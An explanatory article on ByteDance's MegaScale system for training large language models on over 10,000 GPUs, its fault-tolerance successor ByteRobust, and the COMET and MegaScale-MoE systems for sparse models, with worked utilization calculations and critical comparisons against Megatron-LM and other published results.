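# ByteDance's MegaScale and its research on efficient large-scale AI training

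## What is MegaScale, and how does it keep more than 10,000 GPUs busy?

MegaScale is a software system for training a single large language model on more than 10,000 graphics processors (GPUs). ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, developed it with Peking University and uses it to train models for its own products. Jiang, Lin and colleagues described the system in the paper *MegaScale* in February 2024 and presented the paper that April at NSDI, a conference on networked systems.

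MegaScale's best-known result comes from a test on 12,288 GPUs with a model of 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. MegaScale reached 55.2% of the chips' theoretical peak computing speed. Megatron-LM, the open-source Nvidia training framework that MegaScale builds on, reached 41.2% on the same cluster. ByteDance's Seed team, which develops the company's models, later published systems for surviving hardware failures and for training sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each piece of text.

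### Splitting one model across thousands of chips

Training repeats one step many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of text. The backward pass then computes gradients, which indicate how each parameter should change, and the optimizer uses them to update the parameters.

A single GPU has neither the memory nor the speed to train a large model. At two bytes each, the 175 billion parameters of OpenAI's GPT-3 take up 350 gigabytes, while Nvidia's A100 chip holds at most 80. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, estimated that training GPT-3 on one V100, an older Nvidia chip, would take about 288 years. Engineers therefore split the work across many GPUs in three ways, which they usually combine.

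Data parallelism gives each group of GPUs its own copy of the model and a different share of the batch. The groups combine their gradients once per step, so the copies stay identical.

Tensor parallelism splits the large matrices in each layer across several GPUs, which multiply their pieces at the same time. The GPUs must merge their results twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. This creates a lot of traffic, so engineers normally keep it inside one server, where the links are fastest.

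Pipeline parallelism splits a model's layers into stages on different GPUs, with each stage passing its results to the next. Engineers divide each batch into microbatches that move through the stages one after another. At the start of a training step, the later stages wait for their first input. At the end, they finish first and wait while the backward pass continues through the earlier stages. This idle time is called the "pipeline bubble". With *p* stages and *m* microbatches, Narayanan and colleagues put it at (*p* − 1)/*m* of the ideal computing time. If each GPU holds *v* separate chunks of layers instead of one, the bubble shrinks to (*p* − 1)/(*vm*), but the GPUs exchange *v* times as much data.

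MegaScale's 12,288-GPU run used all three. It split each layer across the 8 GPUs of one server and the 96 layers across 8 servers, and ran 192 copies of this arrangement in parallel (8 × 8 × 192 = 12,288). Each copy processed 32 of the 6,144 text sequences in a batch. If each microbatch was one sequence, the bubble with six chunks per GPU was 7/(6 × 32), or 3.6%. With the same batch on a quarter of the GPUs, each copy would get 128 sequences and the bubble would be under 1%. This is one reason utilization tends to fall when a cluster grows but the batch size stays the same.

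### What 55.2% means

Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) is the rate at which chips perform the arithmetic a model's training requires, divided by their combined theoretical peak. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. MFU counts only work that the model itself requires. Engineers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them later, which keeps a chip busy without raising its MFU. Nvidia's *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) separates MFU from "hardware" utilization, which includes the repeated work. Narayanan and colleagues reported 52% of peak on 3,072 GPUs, but their formula counts an extra forward pass for recomputation. Without it, the figure is about 39%.

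The published timings are enough to check MegaScale's number. One step took 6.34 seconds and covered 6,144 sequences of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), which makes 1.98 million tokens per second. As Jiang and colleagues note in their conference slides, training takes about six operations per parameter per token: two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. For 175 billion parameters that is 1.05 trillion operations per token. The A100's peak with 16-bit numbers is 312 teraFLOP/s (trillion operations per second), so

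$$\frac{1.984\times10^{6}\ \text{tokens/s}\times 1.05\times10^{12}\ \text{FLOP/token}}{12{,}288\times 312\times10^{12}\ \text{FLOP/s}}\approx 54.3\%$$

Attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another, adds more operations. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) gives the usual formula for these as 12 × layers × width × sequence length. Here that is 12 × 96 × 12,288 × 2,048, or 29 billion operations per token, which raises the result to 55.8%. The reported 55.2% lies between the results with and without these operations, as expected for a model that skips part of its attention (explained below).

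The results table appears to have a one-digit misprint. It lists the run's total throughput as 2,166.3 petaFLOP/s (thousand trillion operations per second), which would be 56.5% of the peak, but the run's MFU of 55.2% corresponds to 2,116.3 petaFLOP/s.

### Changing the model

Some of MegaScale's techniques alter the model or the way it learns. The largest gain of this kind comes from the parallel transformer block. A transformer, the standard design for language models, is a stack of blocks, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part (MLP). LN stands for layer normalization, which rescales the numbers. In the standard block, the MLP has to wait for the result of the attention:

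$$y = x + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(x + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{LN}(x))))$$

In the parallel version both parts start from the same input:

$$y = x + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(x)) + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{LN}(x))$$

Google's *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022), which is about running trained models, gives three reasons the parallel block is faster. It needs one normalization instead of two. Several of its matrices can be merged into larger ones, which chips multiply more efficiently. It also removes one of the two rounds of communication that tensor parallelism needs in each layer. But its formula gives different results from the standard block's, so the quality of a model that uses it needs checking.

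In sliding-window attention, each token attends to a fixed number *w* of nearby tokens instead of all *s* tokens in the sequence. This reduces attention computation from *s* × *s* to *s* × *w*. Information can still travel further than *w* tokens, because each layer extends its reach by another window. With sequences of 2,048 tokens, this saves little because attention is under 3% of the arithmetic.

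The third change is the LAMB optimizer, which Jiang and colleagues found allowed a batch four times as large without loss of accuracy. A larger batch has more microbatches, but filling and draining the pipeline takes the same time however many pass through, so one large step wastes a quarter as much time as the four smaller steps it replaces. The formula above therefore gives a 75% reduction in the bubble, though Jiang and colleagues report 87.5%.

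### Hiding the communication

The remaining optimizations don't change the model. Most of them rely on overlap, which means moving data between GPUs while the GPUs compute, so that the transfer adds little or no time. The three kinds of parallelism have different dependencies, so they need different overlap techniques.

In data parallelism, each GPU stores only a share of the optimizer's data. It therefore has to collect updated parameters before the forward pass and send gradients after the backward pass. MegaScale does this separately for each chunk of layers, so that one chunk's transfer runs during another chunk's computation. The first transfer has no earlier computation to overlap with, so MegaScale starts it at the beginning of the step, while the training data are still loading.

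In pipeline parallelism, software often ties sending and receiving together, so the slower operation holds up the other. But at the start of a step, a stage needs only its incoming data to begin work. MegaScale separates the two operations and sends the outgoing data during the computation.

Communication is harder to hide in tensor parallelism because the next multiplication needs the data being sent. MegaScale splits the multiplication into small pieces and starts on the first ones while data for the rest is still arriving. It overlaps the communication with the MLP's multiplications, which are larger than those in the attention part and so hide more of it.

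The engineers also made smaller fixes, such as adopting FlashAttention-2, a faster routine for attention, and merging many tiny operations into fewer large ones. MegaScale prepares the data for the next step while the GPUs are still exchanging gradients. The eight GPUs in a server work on the same text, so one loader now reads it from disk for all of them, instead of eight loaders competing for the same disk.

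ByteDance also tuned the network. Switches choose between equally good routes with a hash, which makes a fixed but effectively random choice, so two heavy streams can land on the same link. ByteDance made each link going up from the bottom layer of switches twice as fast as the links going down to the servers, connected each server's eight network cards to eight different switches, and placed machines that exchange a lot of data under the same switch. It also wrote its own congestion control, which combines measured round-trip times with warning marks from the switches.

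Before training starts, GPUs must form communication groups. With Megatron-LM on 2,048 GPUs, this took 1,047 seconds, more than 17 minutes, at every launch. Part of the delay came from a small database inside PyTorch, the underlying software library, which handled requests one at a time. Replacing it with Redis, a non-blocking database, cut the time to 361 seconds. Most of the remaining time went into global barriers, points at which every process waits for all the others. The engineers reordered the creation of groups so that the time spent on barriers grew in proportion to the number of GPUs rather than its square. Start-up then took under 5 seconds on 2,048 GPUs and under 30 seconds on more than 10,000. Faster start-up matters a great deal when debugging code or restarting after a failure, though it does not raise the MFU.

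### The comparison with Megatron-LM

Jiang and colleagues trained a 175-billion-parameter model with MegaScale and with Megatron-LM, using the same batch size. On 3,072 GPUs, MegaScale used 59.1% of the GPUs' theoretical peak throughput and Megatron-LM used 48.7%. On 12,288 GPUs, the figures were 55.2% and 41.2%, making MegaScale 1.34 times as fast. At that speed, training on 300 billion tokens takes 1.75 days instead of 2.37.

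The lead is much smaller in their other scaling test, which used a model with 530 billion parameters and increased the batch size with the cluster, up to 11,200 GPUs. MegaScale's MFU was at most 6.1 percentage points higher there. Growing the batch with the cluster keeps the amount of computation each GPU does per exchange of gradients constant, so there is less delay to hide. The authors consider the fixed batch more realistic, because a batch cannot grow forever without harming what the model learns. That is a fair argument, but the 1.34 therefore comes from the setting hardest on the baseline.

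To find out which techniques mattered, they added them one at a time on 256 GPUs:

| Added to Megatron-LM | MFU | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 47.7% | |
| Parallel transformer block | 52.3% | 4.6 |
| Sliding-window attention | 53.3% | 1.0 |
| Overlap in tensor parallelism | 55.5% | 2.2 |
| Overlap in pipeline parallelism | 58.0% | 2.5 |
| Overlap in data parallelism | 59.5% | 1.5 |
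| Faster operators | 61.2% | 1.7 |
| Data loading and other fixes | 62.3% | 1.1 |
| LAMB, with a batch three times as large | 65.3% | 3.0 |

Of the 17.6 points, 5.6 come from changing the architecture and 3.0 from enlarging the batch. So about half the gain comes from changing the model and its training setup rather than from running the same model faster. The network tuning doesn't contribute to the gain because both systems used it.

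Part of the total gain also comes from a larger batch. The 47.7% baseline used a batch of 256, while the final 65.3% used a batch of 768. Elsewhere in the paper, Megatron-LM reaches 53.0% on the same 256 GPUs with a batch of 768, so MegaScale's lead at equal batch size is 12.3 points. If the architectural changes add as many points at the larger batch, they account for nearly half of that lead. The headline comparison uses equal batch sizes, but its 14-point lead also includes the architectural changes. How much each change contributes to that lead is unknown, because the step-by-step test used only 256 GPUs. Overlapping communication with computation probably contributes more at 12,288 GPUs, where communication takes a larger share of the time.

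MegaScale's reported MFU is not inflated by counting work that its sliding-window attention skips. For the runs on 3,072 GPUs, dividing the reported operations per second by the reported tokens per second gives 1.065 trillion operations per token for MegaScale and 1.077 trillion for Megatron-LM, so the MFU calculation evidently includes less work per token for MegaScale.

Jiang and colleagues present the joint design of algorithm and system as a principle of the project. Changing the model to speed up training is legitimate if the resulting model is as good. They checked this in controlled tests on a model of 13 billion parameters, because they lacked the resources to test a larger one. With the parallel block and the sliding window, the model's loss (prediction error) was comparable to the baseline's after more than 100 billion tokens. With LAMB and a batch four times as large, its loss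 matched that of the common Adam optimizer after about 250 billion tokens.

The MegaScale paper offers two pieces of evidence for larger models. The first is Google's work on PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, which the paper cites as showing that the parallel block does no harm at hundreds of billions of parameters. But Google didn't test the block's effect at that scale. It found a small loss of quality at 8 billion parameters and none at 62 billion, then extrapolated to the full size. The second is ByteDance's own production run, which kept converging over several weeks on more than 10,000 GPUs. ByteDance didn't train a matching model with a standard architecture for comparison, so the run shows that such a model trains properly, but not whether a conventional one would have ended up slightly better.

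The baseline was also not the newest Megatron-LM. ByteDance had chosen a fixed version for its stability and features when the experiments began, months before publication, and the paper doesn't compare MegaScale with a later one. Nvidia had meanwhile published strong results. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* reports 54.2% for a 530-billion-parameter model on 2,240 A100s without overlapping the gradient exchange, and adds that efficient overlap could remove almost all of that exchange's overhead. An up-to-date Megatron-LM might well have narrowed the gap.

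### Utilization since 2024

Later figures from other developers are mostly lower. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported 43% on 8,192 of Nvidia's newer H100 chips, 41% on 16,384, and 38% when it trained on very long sequences. Meta attributes the drop from 43% to 41% to each copy of the model processing a smaller batch.

Meta's lower percentage does not mean that its engineers did worse. An H100's 16-bit peak is 989 teraFLOP/s, more than three times that of an A100, so at 41% each of Meta's chips did about 400 teraFLOP/s of useful work, compared with 172 for each of ByteDance's. A higher peak is also harder to reach. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) points out that Nvidia has sped up matrix multiplication far more than the chip's other arithmetic, so everything else in a training step now takes up a larger share of the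 time.

Ordinary training jobs have much lower MFU than showcase runs. Pedersen and colleagues at Nvidia found that training MFU averaged about 20% across a set of the company's large internal clusters, where 35% to 50% counts as healthy. The mean was 25.1% among 608 training jobs on H100s.

Many recent models are also sparse, and sparse models use less of a chip's computing capacity. Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that matrix multiplication takes about 70% of the running time in the dense Llama 3 model with 405 billion parameters, but under 50% in the sparse DeepSeek-V3. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a steady utilization of 21% for training a sparse model with 501 billion parameters on Nvidia's B300 chips.

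Number formats make comparison even harder, because chips work faster with shorter numbers and each format therefore has its own peak speed. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports 368 teraFLOP/s per chip for DeepSeek-V3 with 8-bit numbers on H100s, which is 19% of the 8-bit peak or 37% of the 16-bit peak. Pedersen and colleagues saw the MFU of one large job rise when its engineers switched from mixed short formats to 16-bit numbers only. The job ran no faster, but its MFU was now calculated against a lower peak. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* divides the work of 4-bit training by the 16-bit peak, so utilization can exceed 100%.

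The numerator is no more reliable. In a language model each token attends only to earlier ones, so half of the attention table is empty. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026), on training with Huawei's Ascend chips, counts only the filled half, while the formula in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* counts the whole table. The choice hardly matters for MegaScale's short sequences, but it changes the result by about a ninth for the FP4 paper's 8-billion-parameter model, which uses sequences of 8,192 tokens. Mistakes can have a much larger effect. Pedersen and colleagues found a job whose reported MFU of 54.27% was among the best in the fleet. Megatron-LM's counter had used too large a width for the experts in this sparse model, and the corrected figure was 18.45%.

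Even with the chip, format and model fixed, utilization depends heavily on how engineers divide the work. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) measured utilization of 35% to 63% for a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on 64 A100s, depending on the mix of tensor and pipeline parallelism and the size of the microbatches. The best mix depends on the links between chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a variant of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with export rules, with links inside the server of 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), tensor parallelism was too inefficient over such links, so DeepSeek trained without it.

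## How does a training run survive constant hardware failures?

The 55.2% utilization in MegaScale's headline test measures training speed only while the job is running. Training a large model takes weeks or months, and on more than 10,000 GPUs something breaks almost every day.

One broken GPU usually stops all the others. The GPUs wait for one another's results many times in each step, so if one never sends its results, the delay spreads until the whole cluster is idle and the job times out. The remaining GPUs cannot continue without it because communication software typically fixes its list of participants at launch (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*). Every process therefore has to reconnect, and training resumes from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the parameters and the optimizer's data.

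*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 466 interruptions during 54 days of training Meta's largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs, or one every 2.78 hours. Meta had planned 47 of them, and it attributed about 78% of the other 419 to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, which is about one hardware failure every four hours. ByteDance's engineers later cited the 2.78-hour figure, which covers all interruptions, as Meta's rate of hardware failures.

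### From heartbeat to restart

Jiang and colleagues designed MegaScale to handle most failures without an engineer. A central program, the driver, supervises the job. A monitoring program on each machine regularly sends the driver a heartbeat message with the state of the training processes, their logs and the volume of network traffic. Every training step moves data in much the same pattern, so a drop in traffic can reveal a fault that has produced no error message. If the traffic drops or fluctuates, the driver alerts an engineer. If the traffic stops, a process fails or a heartbeat doesn't arrive in time, the driver starts recovery itself.

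The driver suspends training on every machine and starts self-tests on each one. The tests measure the links between a machine's network cards, memory and GPUs, then the exchange of data among its GPUs, and finally communication with neighboring machines. They have to be short, because training is paused, but accurate enough not to exclude healthy machines. The driver then reports the faulty machines to Kubernetes, the software that assigns machines to jobs. Kubernetes replaces them with an equal number of machines that have passed the tests.

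A job that fails loses all work since its last checkpoint, so engineers want to save often. But saving interrupts training, so MegaScale does it in two stages. Each GPU first copies its data into its machine's memory, which takes several seconds, and resumes training. A background process then moves the copy to a shared file system, which takes much longer.

After a failure, thousands of GPUs need data from that file system at once, and its bandwidth limits how soon training can resume. But many of them need the same data. The 12,288-GPU layout has 192 copies of the model, so 192 GPUs hold each slice of the parameters. MegaScale has one worker in each such group read the shared data and broadcast it to the rest, so the file system sends it once instead of 192 times.

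Jiang and colleagues report that a ByteDance production run lasting several weeks restarted more than 100 times, and that MegaScale handled over 90% of the faults automatically. Detection and diagnosis took less than 10 minutes on average, and the job returned to the point it had reached before the fault within 15 minutes. The effective training time ratio (ETTR), the share of total time spent on productive training, was over 90%.

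These figures are consistent with a four-week run. A hundred restarts at 25 minutes each take about 42 hours, which is 6% of four weeks. An ETTR of 90% would leave another 25 hours for the faults that needed an engineer, or two and a half hours each if there were ten. The paper doesn't give the run's exact length, but two weeks would be too short, because the restarts alone would take up 12% of the time.

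### Machines that slow the job without failing

A job can have a high ETTR and still run slowly, since slow steps can count as productive time. A machine slower than the rest, known as a straggler, slows the whole job without stopping it.

Jiang and colleagues noticed that the same job reached a different MFU each time they launched it, though tests of single GPUs showed no clear differences. They wrote a tool that timed the important parts of each step on every GPU and displayed the results as a heat map. About 0.5% of the machines were substantially slower than the others, which would be about eight machines in a cluster of 12,288 GPUs. Each launch used a somewhat different set of machines, so its speed depended on which slow ones it included. Once the engineers excluded the slow machines, peak MFU was consistent from run to run.

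MFU also fell gradually during long runs. Steps took longer although their computation did not, so the delay had to be in the communication. The network was as fast as before, so the remaining explanation was that some GPUs started the final exchange of gradients late and the others waited for them. In a small experiment with pairs of GPUs, first one lagged and then the other, by a growing margin. The engineers traced the lag to irregular code in the forward pass, such as garbage collection, which pauses a program to free unused memory. Processes paused at different moments, and each pause delayed the rest of the cluster. After the engineers changed or removed this code, MFU no longer declined significantly.

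ByteDance later measured how common such delays are. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, examined 3,079 jobs that ran on at least 128 GPUs between January and May 2024. They simulated how long each job would have taken if comparable operations had all taken the same time. Stragglers slowed 42.5% of the jobs by at least 10% and wasted 10.4% of all GPU time.

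Faulty machines caused most of the delay in only 1.7% of the slowed jobs, though those jobs took about three times as long as they should have. ByteDance's health checks probably keep this share low by catching bad machines early. Uneven division of the work was a much more common cause. The last pipeline stage also computes the model's output and loss, and in 39.3% of jobs it accounted for most of the delay. Differences in text length affected 21.4% of the slowed jobs. Attention computation grows with the square of a text's length, so one text of 32,000 tokens needs 32 times as much of it as 32 texts of 1,000 tokens.

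### ByteRobust: isolate first, explain later

In October 2025 ByteDance presented a newer system, ByteRobust, at SOSP, a conference on operating systems. In *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) name several weaknesses of MegaScale. It can detect a collapse in network traffic but cannot isolate the machine responsible, so an engineer has to investigate. Its diagnosis relies largely on logs and tests after the job has stopped. It also has no strategy for backing up checkpoints on other machines.

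Wan and colleagues counted the incidents in 778,135 training jobs over three months:

| Kind of incident | Most common symptoms | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit failure, with a clear error | CUDA (GPU software) errors: 19,968; CPU overload: 6,095; CPU out of memory: 5,567 | 39,687 | 71.7% |
| Implicit failure, without a clear error | Job hangs: 5,506; falling MFU: 442; invalid numbers: 148 | 6,096 | 11.0% |
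| Manual restart | Changes to code or data | 9,582 | 17.3% |

This is only one incident for every 14 jobs, so most jobs must have been small or short. Explicit failures are easier to handle because they take about a minute to detect and 2 to 15 minutes to trace to their source. A hung job may produce no message until it times out after 30 or 60 minutes. Silent data corruption, in which a chip computes wrong results without reporting an error, can be even worse. ByteDance once needed more than eight hours of testing to find the GPUs responsible.

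ByteRobust prioritizes isolating suspect machines quickly over finding the exact cause of a failure. It checks the network, GPUs and operating systems every few seconds during training. When a check clearly points to one machine, ByteRobust replaces that machine without further tests. Otherwise it stops the job and runs diagnostics. If these find nothing, it restarts the job on the same machines, in case the fault was temporary. If the job fails again, ByteRobust returns to an earlier version of the code, because engineers keep changing the code during a run and often introduce errors. In 19 jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs, immediate replacement resolved 32.5% of failures, restarting on the same machines 22.7%, and code rollback 9.2%.

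For 1.2% of failures, ByteRobust had to rerun a reduced version of the job on small groups of machines, using two different groupings. With 24 machines numbered 0 to 23, the first grouping puts neighbors together (0–3, 4–7 and so on), and the second takes every sixth machine (0, 6, 12 and 18, then 1, 7, 13 and 19, and so on). If the fault appears in the group 12–15 and in the group 1, 7, 13 and 19, it must be in machine 13, the only one in both. The method works only if a single machine is faulty and the fault recurs during the test.

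When a job hangs, ByteRobust compares stack traces, which show what function each process is executing. Most healthy machines are waiting at the same point, so different traces suggest a problem. ByteRobust finds the parallel group that the unusual machines share, such as one pipeline, and removes the whole group. In a 9,600-GPU job, a pipeline takes up eight machines, of which usually only one or two are faulty. Removing the healthy ones as well wastes relatively little GPU time. Each minute that the whole job stands still wastes 160 GPU-hours, which six idle machines would take more than three hours to waste.

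Replacements come from warm standbys, spare machines that have already passed their tests and loaded the necessary software. ByteRobust uses past failure rates to choose how many standbys should be enough 99% of the time. A job on 1,024 machines needs four. For code changes, ByteRobust uses a "hot update", which keeps the same machines and their software environment. In a test on 16,384 GPUs, this took 65 seconds, compared with 768 seconds for resubmitting the job. Less urgent changes wait up to 24 hours for the next failure, since that will stop the job anyway.

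ByteRobust can also save a checkpoint at every step. Each machine keeps one copy in its own memory and sends another to a partner machine during gaps in the training traffic. The partner belongs to different parallel groups where possible, so that removing a whole group doesn't destroy both copies. Saving at every step reduced MFU by less than 0.9% in tests. Megatron-LM's method, which stops training while it saves, reduced MFU by more than half at the same frequency.

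### How much the 97% shows

ByteRobust's best-known result is an ETTR of 97% in a three-month run that trained a dense model with more than 70 billion parameters on 9,600 Nvidia Hopper GPUs. In the detailed results, ETTR plateaued at "up to 97%" and declined slightly later, when new code for training on long texts caused several failures. ETTR was lower in a one-month run with a sparse model, whose many custom optimizations led to more rollbacks and manual restarts.

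The runs behind MegaScale's figure of over 90% and ByteRobust's 97% used different chips and models and lasted for different periods, and Wan and colleagues don't compare the two systems on the same job. The difference therefore doesn't measure ByteRobust's advantage over MegaScale. Both figures are also ByteDance's own, for its own clusters.

The difference may come mainly from less frequent incidents rather than faster recovery. Wan and colleagues list 175 resolved incidents for the dense run. If the list is complete, incidents occurred about every 12 hours, compared with at least one every 7 hours in a four-week MegaScale run. The lost 3% of three months, about 65 hours, would then average 22 minutes per incident, close to the 25 minutes assumed above for MegaScale.

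Some failures also remain slow to fix. ByteRobust took an average of 71 minutes to resolve cases of invalid numbers, and Nvidia's diagnostic tool detects only 70% of silent data corruption in ByteDance's clusters.

Other companies achieve similar results with simpler recovery. Salpekar and colleagues report an effective training time of 95% to 97% for a recurring Meta job that ran on about 32,000 GPUs and restarted completely after each failure.

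### Restarting only part of the job

Full restarts waste a larger share of training time on larger clusters. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 18 minutes and take 10 minutes to recover, leaving only 44% of the time for training. Meta's method restarts only the copy of the model that uses the failed GPU, while the other copies keep training. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall to 3 minutes, which would raise effective training time to 80%. Each step uses less data while a copy is missing, but experiments on 256 GPUs found no significant effect on the model's quality.

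Another approach is to reuse what is still in memory. Kim, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Leto*, cite ByteDance's finding that restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures. In such cases the GPUs still work, but a normal restart discards the model in their memory and loads an older checkpoint. Leto keeps the model's data outside the training process, so a replacement process prepared in advance can continue with it. On clusters of 6 and 72 A100s, it recovered 3.6 to 6.5 times as fast as the best checkpoint-based systems tested.

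Full restarts also waste a lot of time in reinforcement learning, where some GPUs generate answers and others, the trainers, update the model based on the answers' scores. Generating the answers often takes most of the time, but when a trainer fails, ByteRobust restarts the whole job and loses unfinished answers. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) introduces a rival system, RobustRL, which restarts only the trainers and preserves the answers.

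Chen and colleagues compared ByteRobust and RobustRL on 128 GPUs, using models of 8 and 32 billion parameters and tasks in mathematics and software engineering. They killed all the trainer processes once every ten steps, at a random moment. ByteRobust's restarts added about 20% to the training time, while RobustRL's added less than 5%. On the mathematics task with the smaller model, ETTR was about 60% with ByteRobust and 80% with RobustRL.

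The test used only ByteRobust's restart on the same machines, so it measures the overhead of a full restart rather than the performance of the complete system. Chen and colleagues call the failure rate extreme, and the gap would probably be much smaller at the failure rate of ByteDance's three-month run. The comparison is also not fully independent, since Baoquan Zhong is an author of both papers.

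## How do COMET and UltraMem make sparse models cheaper?

In a dense model, every parameter helps process every token, so a larger model needs more computation. Sparse models avoid this by using only some of their parameters for each token. But their GPUs spend a lot of time sending tokens to one another, and they must read many parameters from memory when the finished model generates text. COMET, a ByteDance system from February 2025, hides most of the time spent sending tokens. UltraMem, a model design that ByteDance first published in November 2024, reduces the amount read from memory.

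### Why experts are costly to use

Most sparse models are mixtures of experts (MoE). An MoE layer replaces the feed-forward part of a transformer block with several networks, called experts. A small router scores the experts for each token and picks the few with the highest scores. Each chosen expert processes the token with two matrix multiplications, and the layer adds up the results, weighted by the router's scores. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token, so only about 14 billion of its 45 billion parameters are active for any one token.

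A large MoE model's experts don't fit on one GPU, so expert parallelism places a few on each. In every MoE layer, each token's data has to travel to the GPUs that hold its experts and back. *Comet* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that communication took up 47% of the forward pass on average when several popular MoE models ran on eight H800 GPUs with Megatron-LM. *MegaScale-MoE* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that communication took up 43.6% of the forward pass and 32% of training as a whole for an internal ByteDance model.

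Some of this time is spent waiting, because routers send more tokens to some experts than to others, and the GPUs with little work have to wait for the overloaded ones. *LAER-MoE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that uneven routing raised the exchange's share of Mixtral's training time from under 10% to over 40%. Newer models tend to have hundreds of small experts instead of a few large ones, and *UltraEP* (Wei, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that the load on each of these experts changes sharply from one small batch to the next. In its tests, the busiest GPU had up to four times the average load.

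### A token's path through COMET

Earlier systems hid part of the communication time by splitting the tokens into chunks and sending one chunk while the experts processed another. But GPUs multiply small chunks less efficiently, and no computation overlaps with the arrival of the first chunk or the return of the last. These systems also ran communication and computation as separate GPU programs, or kernels, which gave engineers little control over how the two shared the chip.

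Dividing the work more finely is difficult because GPUs send tokens individually but multiply them in larger tiles. One tile may cover 128 tokens for the same expert, and those tokens can come from every GPU in the server. The multiplication can't start until they have all arrived. COMET reorders the work so that each tile depends on as little remote data as possible.

A token arrives at its expert as a list of numbers, one for each embedding dimension (4,096 in Mixtral). The tokens sent to the experts on a GPU form a table with a row for each token and a column for each dimension. The first multiplication combines all the numbers in a row, but each token's result is independent of the other tokens, so COMET splits the table by token. It sorts the tokens by the GPU they came from and starts with those already on the expert's GPU while the others are still arriving.

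After the second multiplication, a token that went to two experts has two rows of results, which COMET has to add together. This addition combines different rows but never different columns, so COMET splits the results into blocks of columns, along the embedding dimension. It computes the first block for all the experts, then the next block, and so on, and it can add up and send each block while it computes the following one. With 4,096 columns and blocks 128 columns wide, the first block is ready after about 3% of the multiplication. If COMET finished each expert before starting the next, it could not start adding until all of them were done.

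COMET handles both communication and computation in a single fused kernel. A kernel consists of thread blocks, groups of threads that each run on one of the chip's processors. Reading data from another GPU is slow, and a block that waits for it delays its own multiplications. COMET therefore assigns each block either communication or computation.

The best number of communication blocks depends on the workload. On a Hopper GPU with 132 thread blocks, when all eight GPUs shared every expert's matrices, 18 communication blocks worked best for 4,096 tokens and 26 for 16,384 tokens. When only four GPUs shared each expert, 46 worked best for 16,384 tokens. COMET includes several ready-made kernels that divide the blocks differently. Engineers time them before deployment, and COMET uses the fastest for each configuration.

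### How much faster COMET is

Zhang and colleagues report that COMET's average speedup was 1.96 times for a single MoE layer and 1.71 times for whole models (Mixtral, Qwen2-MoE and Phi-3.5-MoE). Both figures are averages over four competing systems, two of which don't overlap communication with computation at all. COMET's running time was 31.8% lower than that of Tutel, the strongest competitor, which does overlap them. That is a speedup of 1.47 times.

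In a test of one layer, COMET hid 86.5% of the communication time, compared with 68.6% for Tutel and 29.2% for FasterMoE, another system that uses overlap. This fits the results for whole models. If communication takes 47% of the time and COMET hides 86.5% of that, the total time falls by 41%, a 1.69x speedup. The gain also comes from COMET's fused kernels, which reduce the overhead of launching many small kernels. That overhead takes up most of the time when there are few tokens.

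COMET's speedup was smaller on slow links. On a server with eight L20 cards, which exchanged data at about 25 gigabytes per second, it was 1.19 to 1.46 times as fast as the other systems. This is probably because overlap hides transfer time only while computation is running, and when the links are slow enough, the experts finish and the GPUs still have to wait for data.

The main tests ran on one server with eight H800s, so they don't measure communication between servers. Zhang and colleagues say COMET has saved "millions of GPU hours" in production clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs, but they publish no calculation. The figure is easy to believe, but it is weak evidence of COMET's speed. Ten thousand GPUs provide 7.2 million GPU-hours in a 30-day month, so even a 10% saving would reach two million in about three months.

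### MegaScale-MoE

ByteDance and Peking University described MegaScale-MoE in May 2025. It uses fused kernels similar to COMET's and also reduces the amount of data GPUs send.

Engineers often use tensor parallelism to split each layer across the GPUs in a server. MegaScale-MoE instead uses expert parallelism for the experts and, for attention, sequence parallelism, in which each GPU handles part of the text. With *n* GPUs, the data sent for the experts is *k*/*n* of the amount under tensor parallelism, where *k* is the number of experts per token. For attention the fraction is (2 + 2/*m*)/*n*, where *m* is the number of queries that share one set of keys and values. The 352-billion-parameter model in the main test has *k* = 3 and *m* = 4, so on eight GPUs the fractions are 38% for the experts and 31% for attention. Sequence parallelism requires a full copy of the attention parameters on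 every GPU, but this increased memory use by only 1.2% to 5.4%, because most of an MoE model's parameters are in its experts.

MegaScale-MoE also compresses gradients from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers before copies of the model exchange them, which halves the traffic. The GPUs still add the gradients up in 32-bit precision to limit rounding errors. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model, the loss curves with and without compression were nearly identical.

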